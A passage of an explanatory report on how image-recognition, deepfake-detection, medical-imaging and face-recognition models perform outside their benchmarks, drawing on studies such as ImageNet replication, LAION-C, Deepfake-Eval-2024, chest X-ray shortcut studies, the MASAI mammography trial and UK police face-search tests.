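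The first row is puzzling, however, because the matched pictures had a slightly higher selection rate than ImageNet's own and so should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to the small number of votes per picture. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would tick a picture. Most photographs in the unfiltered Flickr pool are poor examples of their class, so if one gets eight ticks out of ten, its true share is probably below 80%. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a filter, so an ImageNet picture with eight ticks is more likely to have a true share of 80% or higher.

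Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. After ten flips of every coin, a few fair ones will have landed heads every time. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips they will still behave like fair coins.

A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that n annotators judge each picture, and that two numbers, α and β, describe how selection rates are spread in the Flickr pool. Under the model's assumptions, the rebuilt test set is a mixture:

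n / (n + α + β) × (the intended distribution) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × (the unfiltered pool)

If α and β are both 2, ten annotators produce a set in which 71% of the pictures follow the intended distribution and 29% follow the unfiltered pool's distribution. With 40 annotators, the 29% falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture in both sets to 40 new annotators. The average selection rate was 85.2% for the ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, so the new pictures were less recognisable after all. Both rates are higher than before, probably because they screened the annotators. After correcting for this difference in recognisability, they estimate that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remain unexplained, give or take 1.5.

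So about 70% of the drop comes from a change in difficulty, and 3.6 points is a much better estimate than 11.7 of the effect of changing only the sample of pictures. The part due to difficulty still matters in deployment, because the harder pictures are ordinary photographs that people can recognise. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people on the task and compared them with the best models of 2020. On the 590 object classes, the people's accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the old test set and 11% higher on the new one, so the less recognisable pictures lowered the models' accuracy more than the people's.

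### Models that learned from the web

Those models had mostly learned from ImageNet's training pictures. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images scraped from the web with little filtering, such as those in the LAION datasets. They do much better on the older tests of unfamiliar pictures, but the reason is hard to determine.

ImageNet-C, long the standard test of this kind, adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage to ImageNet's validation pictures at five levels of strength. These pictures are out-of-distribution for a model trained on clean photographs, but the web is full of blurred, snowy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one of the LAION datasets for these distortions and easily found similar images. A model trained on such data may score well on ImageNet-C because it copes with unfamiliar damage,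 or because its training set included the same kinds of damage.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are too strange to be common even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a different picture of a similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
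- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with hundreds of circles, stars and squares.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches cut from other pictures.

They applied these at five strengths to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave more than 130,000 test images. They also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

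Exposure to the test conditions can raise a model's score substantially. Li and colleagues further trained a large model that had learned from LAION, using 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and its average over all six distortions rose from 57% to about 88%. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed above 99%. Someone who saw only the scores after this training could easily have concluded that the model was very robust.

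The next table shows results without this extra training. ResNet-50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet, EVA-G is the best of the models tested, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI that accepts text and images. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 42.8% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
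| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 65.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 80.1% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 54.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 36.5% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 19.9% | 54.1% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

A few years earlier, people were far better than models at recognising objects in distorted pictures, but that gap has closed. These distortions are rare on the web, so exposure to them during training probably does not fully explain the improvement, and the newer models seem to generalise better. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so current ones may well score higher.

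Some of EVA-G's lead over people may still come from training on similar tasks. Developers train some models of its type to fill in hidden parts of a picture, which resembles the two tests that cover most of the object. Li and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the high scores on those tests. They also suspect that models use the background still visible around the stickers, a shortcut that would fail if the background were misleading. The mosaic, glitched and vertical-line tests offer fewer such aids, and on these the best models and the best people score about the same.

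The absolute scores don't predict how often a model would fail in use. Li and colleagues made the strongest level of each distortion so severe that either people or a standard model could only guess, and ordinary cameras don't produce mosaics.

They also compared which pictures people and models got wrong. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

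where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong about a picture. It is 1 if they always agree in this sense and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. No group of models scored above about 0.45. For someone supervising a deployed model, this means that a picture that looks easy may still be one that the model gets wrong.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Today's general-purpose models fail on some pictures that people find easy, though the best models rarely do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, some text only and others with a picture. The picture tasks include counting the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

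The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the Google researchers tested 18 models on them several times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every group when one success in four tries was enough. But when a model had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower under this stricter rule than when one success in four was enough.

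Much of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from the stricter scoring rather than a loss of ability. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict score is closer to what matters for a system that has to handle the same kind of scene day after day, since succeeding once in four tries would not be enough.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols, perhaps because the models were reasoning from a wrong description of the picture.

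Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so their results do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) instead argues that test builders should establish, independently of model performance, that people can solve a task. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of visual task, including reading text, counting and following moving objects. It also finds that models are consistently weak on tasks that people find easy, so the pattern does not depend on picking questions that models had already failed.

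### Deepfakes in circulation

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording generated or altered with AI, usually to show a person doing or saying something they never did. Detectors score each file by how likely it is to be fake. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, and unlike accuracy, it does not depend on how common fakes are in the test.

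Many detectors score close to the maximum of 1 on academic datasets. These datasets often apply only a few manipulation methods, some of them outdated, to clean source videos. Earlier collections of circulating fakes had a different weakness. Researchers found the fakes by searching for files labelled "deepfake", a label that harmful fakes seldom carry.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used files that people had found suspicious. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used at first mainly by journalists and fact-checkers, and later by the public. Others were posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The files came from 88 websites and include 45 hours of video, 1,975 images, and audio. Seven people labelled them by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation. They left out files they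 could not classify, and images and videos without a realistic face.

The table compares open-source detectors on the datasets used in their original publications and on the circulating files.

| Detector | Type | AUROC on original test data | AUROC on circulating files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 |
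| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues put the average losses at 50% for video and 45% for images, though the video scores in the table give 41%. A percentage of AUROC understates the loss because random guessing scores 0.5. The video detectors' average advantage over guessing fell from 0.43 to 0.05, a loss of almost nine-tenths. The image detectors lost a slightly larger share.

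Other metrics can hide this completely. UFD has the highest F1 score of the three image detectors on the circulating files, at 0.77, because it labels almost every image as fake. About 63% of the images are fake, so it catches all the fakes and is right more often than not.

Part of the loss reflects harder material. People tended to submit files that they could not judge themselves, so both the fakes and the real files are probably more confusing than a random sample from social media. Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. GenConViT's AUROC rose to 0.82, which suggests that unfamiliar data accounts for roughly 0.19 of the 0.33 it had lost. The remaining 0.14 may come from harder files or from the small amount of training data. NPR's AUROC rose to 0.73, while Styleflow and the other two image detectors hardly improved.

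Before retraining, GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. Retraining cut this difference to 5.4%, as one would expect if the detectors had failed only because they had never seen such videos. Retraining did not solve the problem of videos in which only some of the faces are fake or the manipulation is outside the face. Most video detectors are designed on the assumption that a fake affects the whole clip and appears in the face, and even after retraining they were 35.5% less accurate when the manipulation was outside the face.

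Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 14 of them on video or images, using the versions available in December 2024. The companies did not see the files beforehand. The best video detector was 78% accurate with an AUROC of 0.79, about the same as the retrained GenConViT. The best image detector was 82% accurate with an AUROC of 0.90. It missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake.

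That last figure depends on how common fakes are, as with the fall alarms. If one image in 100 were fake, rather than 63 in 100, only about three to five of every ten flags from the same detector would be correct. A fact-checker who receives mostly suspicious files could trust a flag far more than a social network that scans every upload.

None of the commercial detectors reached the 90% accuracy that Chandra and colleagues estimate for human analysts, but the two were not compared in a head-to-head test. The estimate comes from a second check of about a tenth of the files, in which the head of the labelling team disagreed with the first label for 6.6% of the videos and 9% of the images. Most of the disagreements were over whether a file could be judged real or fake at all. The analysts could also look up where a file came from, while the detectors had only the file. The 90% is therefore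 an estimate for trained people who can investigate, and someone scrolling past the same video would probably do much worse.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports similar results from newer tests. Leading detectors' accuracy fell towards chance on Chameleon, a set of generated images that had deceived people online. In a benchmark by Sumsub, simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors, and audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes also found a gap. The paper presents its own detector, which creates an incentive to stress the weaknesses of others, but the results it cites come from separate groups. It names fully generated video as the newest challenge, and the 2024 collection provides little evidence of how detectors handle the video generators that have appeared since.

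## How large is the gap in medical imaging?

Medical imaging has the longest record of external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a site that played no part in its development. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients, and how their doctors write the reports that supply the labels. Researchers have also run trials in which doctors used AI on real patients, and have followed those patients for years, which is rare in the rest of computer vision.

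### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image network to detect signs of pneumonia, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives its AUROC on patients not in the training data.

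| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai model scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai. But the model trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, about 0.033 above the Mount Sinai model, so training at a different hospital explains less than half of the drop. The rest reflects harder images or noisier labels. The NIH model scored only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, but 0.107 lower than the model trained at Mount Sinai. The drop from internal to external score can therefore overstate or understate the effect of unfamiliar data. The Indiana results are less certain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

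The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a test set that mixed their X-rays, far above its score at either hospital alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861 on the mixed set. In Indiana the model scored 0.815, which is no worse than its score within either training hospital. Most of the drop from 0.931 therefore came from losing the advantage of distinguishing the two hospitals.

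Zech and colleagues confirmed that a network can tell the hospitals apart by training one that correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

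Restricting a model to one hospital does not remove such clues either. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers later found that the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers.

To test whether the pneumonia model relied on these differences, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

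| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals mixed | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates are equal, the internal and external scores almost match. As the hospital becomes a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the internal score rises and the score in Indiana falls. Someone choosing among the five models by their internal scores would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana, although the small number of cases there makes the exact order uncertain.

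### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. A model could then predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to see what such models learn.

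The first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second was meant to be cleaner. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays all came from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, although the two groups came from different years and partly from different hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues report that a model trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. A model trained on the Spanish images, which came from a single region, did no better. Its AUROC was 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing scores 0.5, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%.

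The models might have learned real signs of disease that happened to look different elsewhere. To check, the researchers tried simpler networks and also relabelled the Spanish images so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained in both cases.

The researchers then looked for the image features that the models used to make their predictions. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output, often pointed to side markers, image corners and the diaphragm as well as the lungs. A second method used a network that redraws negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed lettering and altered the image borders.

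These methods suggest what a model might be using, but editing an image tests it directly. For one pair of X-rays, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. On the negative image, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. This increase was far larger than chance edits would produce, based on swaps of 1,000 random patches of the same size. The positive image's probability fell only to about 99%, so the model was not relying on the marker alone.

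DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the models' performance. They conclude this partly because even the external score may depend on shortcuts. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model that uses these clues may do well there without detecting signs of disease. Zech and colleagues give a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could pass tests at hospitals everywhere and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, the ones who need the diagnosis.

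These COVID-19 models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the models had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for care or only for research.

The problem also depends on who assembles the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) searched four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had compiled, but not in the three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

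### How much radiology models usually lose

Both studies examined conditions that favour shortcuts, so the losses they found are probably larger than usual. Reviews of published external validations give a better idea of the typical loss. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms. The losses below are on a scale from 0 to 1, like AUROC.

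| Change on external data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No decrease | 16 | 19% |
| Decrease of less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Decrease of 0.05 to less than 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Decrease of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

About half of the algorithms therefore held steady, improved or lost less than 0.05, while a quarter lost at least 0.10. None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined predicted the size of the loss, so a hospital could not have used them to tell which group a new model would fall into.

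Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found a similar spread in 77 comparisons. Performance fell by 6% on average, and results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. These averages may be too favourable, because researchers whose model fails elsewhere have less reason to publish. Of the 535 studies in this review, only 109 tested their model at another institution, and only 13 collected their data prospectively.

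The newest general review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), is based on far less evidence. It screened 318 records from 2022 to 2025 and kept six studies. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. Suleman and colleagues also warn of larger losses in specificity, of up to 24 percentage points, but that figure comes from one study. Of the four studies that report specificity on both kinds of data, two found an improvement, one found a fall of one point, and one found a fall from 94% to 70%.

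That last model detected broken neck bones, and its external test used older trauma patients. Its sensitivity stayed almost the same, at 86%, but false alarms rose from 6% to 30% of patients without a fracture. A hospital that monitored only missed fractures would not have noticed the increase. The external test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Two reviews and one multi-site study from 2025 and 2026 show how much results still vary between diseases:

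- **Oesophageal cancer.** *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) pooled models that predict whether treatment has removed a tumour. Sensitivity was 77% on internal data and 73% on external data. Internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026, while external ones fell.
- **Breast masses.** Every model tested in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) did worse on outside data, by 0.12 AUROC on average.
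- **Melanoma of the eye.** *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026) found three externally tested models. One improved from 0.864 to 0.931, one from 0.849 to 0.861, and the third slipped by only 0.005.

A model can score better at a new site without having generalised, because the test images there may be easier. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson writes that one study in Yu and colleagues' review used external data from a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. The difficulty of the test set also mattered for the rebuilt ImageNet.

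High scores without any external test also remain common. *Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Lung Disease Detection* (2026) reports accuracies of 92% to 97% for networks that read chest images. The images all came from single hospitals or from public collections on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

External validation usually applies a model to stored images. In a clinic, someone must also take a usable image, send it to the software and act on the result. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied these steps in 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the software graded the photographs within minutes. Patients had previously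 waited weeks for a specialist to grade them.

Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken. In bright light a patient's pupils stay small, and the photographs come out dim or blurred. The software did not grade photographs below a set quality, and 21% of the 1,838 that nurses submitted in the first six months fell below it. The nurses then had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and lost wages for someone with healthy eyes. The clinics also had to upload every photograph, so slow internet connections made the queues longer.

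These problems can arise even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the photographs it accepts. With 21% of photographs refused, a classifier that was right about 95% of the rest would give a correct answer for only 75% of all photographs, but its accuracy score on gradable images would still be 95%. Refusing a blurred photograph is still safer than guessing, since a patient wrongly told they are healthy could lose their sight. Whether a refusal is acceptable depends on how easily the patient can get another examination.

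The software that runs a model can also cause errors. Hospitals often spread a large model over several processors to make it faster, which slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an abdominal CT scan that a model identified correctly when run on one processor but misidentified as a chest X-ray when run on two.

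They also searched for tiny changes to images that would produce such disagreements. For models that take only images, they succeeded on 21% to 43% of the images they tried. Disagreements should be much rarer in ordinary use, because those rates come from a deliberate search.

### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The best evidence that AI can work in clinical practice comes from mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. They look at hundreds of images a week, nearly all normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a study of Germany's programme, notes that there are too few radiologists for the work.

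The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the software's findings.

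*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They matter because they reveal misses that cannot be identified at the time of screening.

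| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Sensitivity was also higher with AI among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hardest to read (71.1%, compared with 60% without AI), according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

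The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the trial succeeded, but it did not establish that interval cancers became rarer.

Sensitivity counts only the cancers found by the end of follow-up, which affects how to interpret the higher sensitivity with AI support. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The women were randomly assigned, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light after the follow-up period, or never.

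The expert panel considers the extra detections a real benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could test this. If AI support finds cancers earlier, fewer should be found in the AI-supported group in the next round, but MASAI covered only one. AJMC, a medical news outlet, lists other limits, including that the trial took place in one country and did not record ethnicity. Less experienced radiologists might also get different results.

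### Other evidence from approved products

Studies without random assignment mostly agree with MASAI. The expert panel cites one in which cancer detection rose by 17% and false positives fell by 32%, and another in which detection rose by 18%. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If the software's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that this approach worked better than the usual double reading.

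AI's advantage over radiologists in reading mammograms shrinks when the test is more realistic. In reader studies, where both judge a selected set of mammograms, AI had a pooled AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. But *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI did about as well as radiologists when researchers compared it with the original readings for consecutive women screened. The advantage seen in reader studies would probably not carry over to a hospital's own patients.

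Results can also vary with the software version. The Norwegian study that describes MASAI's reading rule compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of one approved model. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under a rule like MASAI's, the remaining cancers would have had one reader instead of two. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers.

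At a 2025 radiology conference, researchers reported that AI in clinical use had rated 69% of screen-detected cancers as high risk and marked them in the right place. This criterion is stricter than a high score alone, so the figure is not directly comparable with the Norwegian ones. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* reports that one of the researchers advised hospitals to validate such software on their own patients before using it and to monitor it afterwards.

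### What the successes have in common

In both Swedish studies, radiologists made the final decision. A radiologist who also reads the image can catch a cancer the software misses or dismiss a false alarm, so the software's errors do less harm. MASAI's results therefore measure the software and radiologists working together, and do not show that the software could work alone.

Breast screening is also an unusually favourable setting. Trained staff use dedicated equipment to take the same standard views of every woman, which probably reduces the kind of lighting and image-quality problems found in the Thai clinics. Screening programmes can count interval cancers to learn what they missed, while a household with a fall detector has no similar record of missed falls.

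Selection also explains part of the success. Researchers are unlikely to run a trial with 100,000 women on software that has already failed on stored images, so these products are not typical of the models in the reviews.

Finally, the trials measured something different from external validation. MASAI measured whether women were better served with Transpara than without it, rather than whether the software did as well in Sweden as on its developer's test data. Ordinary double reading missed about a quarter of the cancers. A model that loses some accuracy at a new hospital can still improve care there if it finds cancers that the radiologists would have missed.

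## How large is the gap in face recognition and automated driving?

Radiologists in the breast screening trials could overrule the software. Police officers can similarly check a face recognition match, but a self-driving car has to act on its model's output within about a second. The public already encounters both technologies, and researchers have tested them outside the benchmark, using street video for face recognition and a real car for driving models.

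### One photograph or a whole watchlist

A face recognition program scores how similar the faces in two photographs are. In one-to-one matching, it compares a face with a single photograph, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against their passport picture. In one-to-many search, it compares a face with every photograph in a gallery, such as a police database or a watchlist of wanted people.

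The operator sets a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a match. The program can miss someone who is in the gallery, or falsely match someone to another person's photograph. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of these programs. According to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a score is not the probability of a match, and each developer uses its own scale. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a threshold of 0.8 in one product is equivalent to 0.8 in another.

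Search is harder than one-to-one matching because every photograph in the gallery is another chance for a false match. If the program falsely matches two strangers with probability f, and the gallery holds N photographs of strangers, then

share of searches with a false match = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ,

which is close to N × f when the result is small. Suppose f is one in 10 million. A search of 10,000 photographs would then produce a false match 0.1% of the time, and a search of 12 million would do so 70% of the time. Some products adjust their scores to the gallery and don't follow this formula.

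Investigators sometimes search with no threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the closest faces, and a reviewer looks through them. If the wanted person is not in the gallery, every face on the list is wrong, so these searches depend entirely on the reviewer.

### What NIST's scores cover

The best programs make very few errors on good photographs. In 2025, the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% on NIST's search of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Accuracy is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, reports that it ranks first in most of NIST's search tests and that its errors on visa and border photographs have fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

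NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The 2019 edition attributes most of the remaining errors to ageing, injury and poor image quality.

Some of NIST's results come from less favourable conditions. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka also used webcam images, side views, press photographs and amateur snapshots in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. An older NIST test used video of people who did not have to look at the camera. Even the more accurate programs in that test identified between about 60% and more than 99% of people, depending on the images and the scenario, according to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*. Those programs are now out of date, but the range shows why a single accuracy figure is of little use without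 a description of the images.

The program a customer runs may also differ from the one NIST tested. Developers submit prototypes, and NIST was preparing a report on how these differ from the products in the field, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. Customers may not install updates either. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that UK police were searching their national database with version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec says the later versions are more accurate and much less biased.

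### A police database searched with good photographs

UK forces run about 25,000 searches a month on that database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The images they search with usually come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a gallery of about 180,000 police custody photographs. With no threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The next table gives the results with a threshold. A hit means the program returned the right person. The false positive columns give the share of searches that returned at least one candidate even though the person was not in the gallery.

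| Threshold | Hits | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the hit rate by 7 percentage points. It also raises the false positive rate for Black women from zero to about one search in ten, while the rate for white people stays near zero. The rate for Black men at 0.80 is only 0.4%, so ethnicity alone does not explain the pattern.

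The Home Office says that at the setting the police use, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the table, hit rates that high appear only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The number of leads the police wanted influenced the choice of setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

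The 99% is probably too high for everyday police work. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and showed the whole face, and photographers retook many of the blurred ones. None came from a doorbell or CCTV camera. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the test gallery. If false positives rose with gallery size as in the formula above, a rate of 0.2% in the test would become roughly 20% in the national database at the same threshold. The actual rate would also depend on who is in the database and how the Cognitec program handles large galleries.

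A false positive in this kind of search puts someone's custody photograph on a list of candidates for a crime they had nothing to do with. It does not lead directly to an arrest, because a trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces, and the police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence. The Home Office has since bought a replacement program from IDEMIA. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that some of its settings combine high accuracy with no significant differences between groups.

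### The same volunteers on the street

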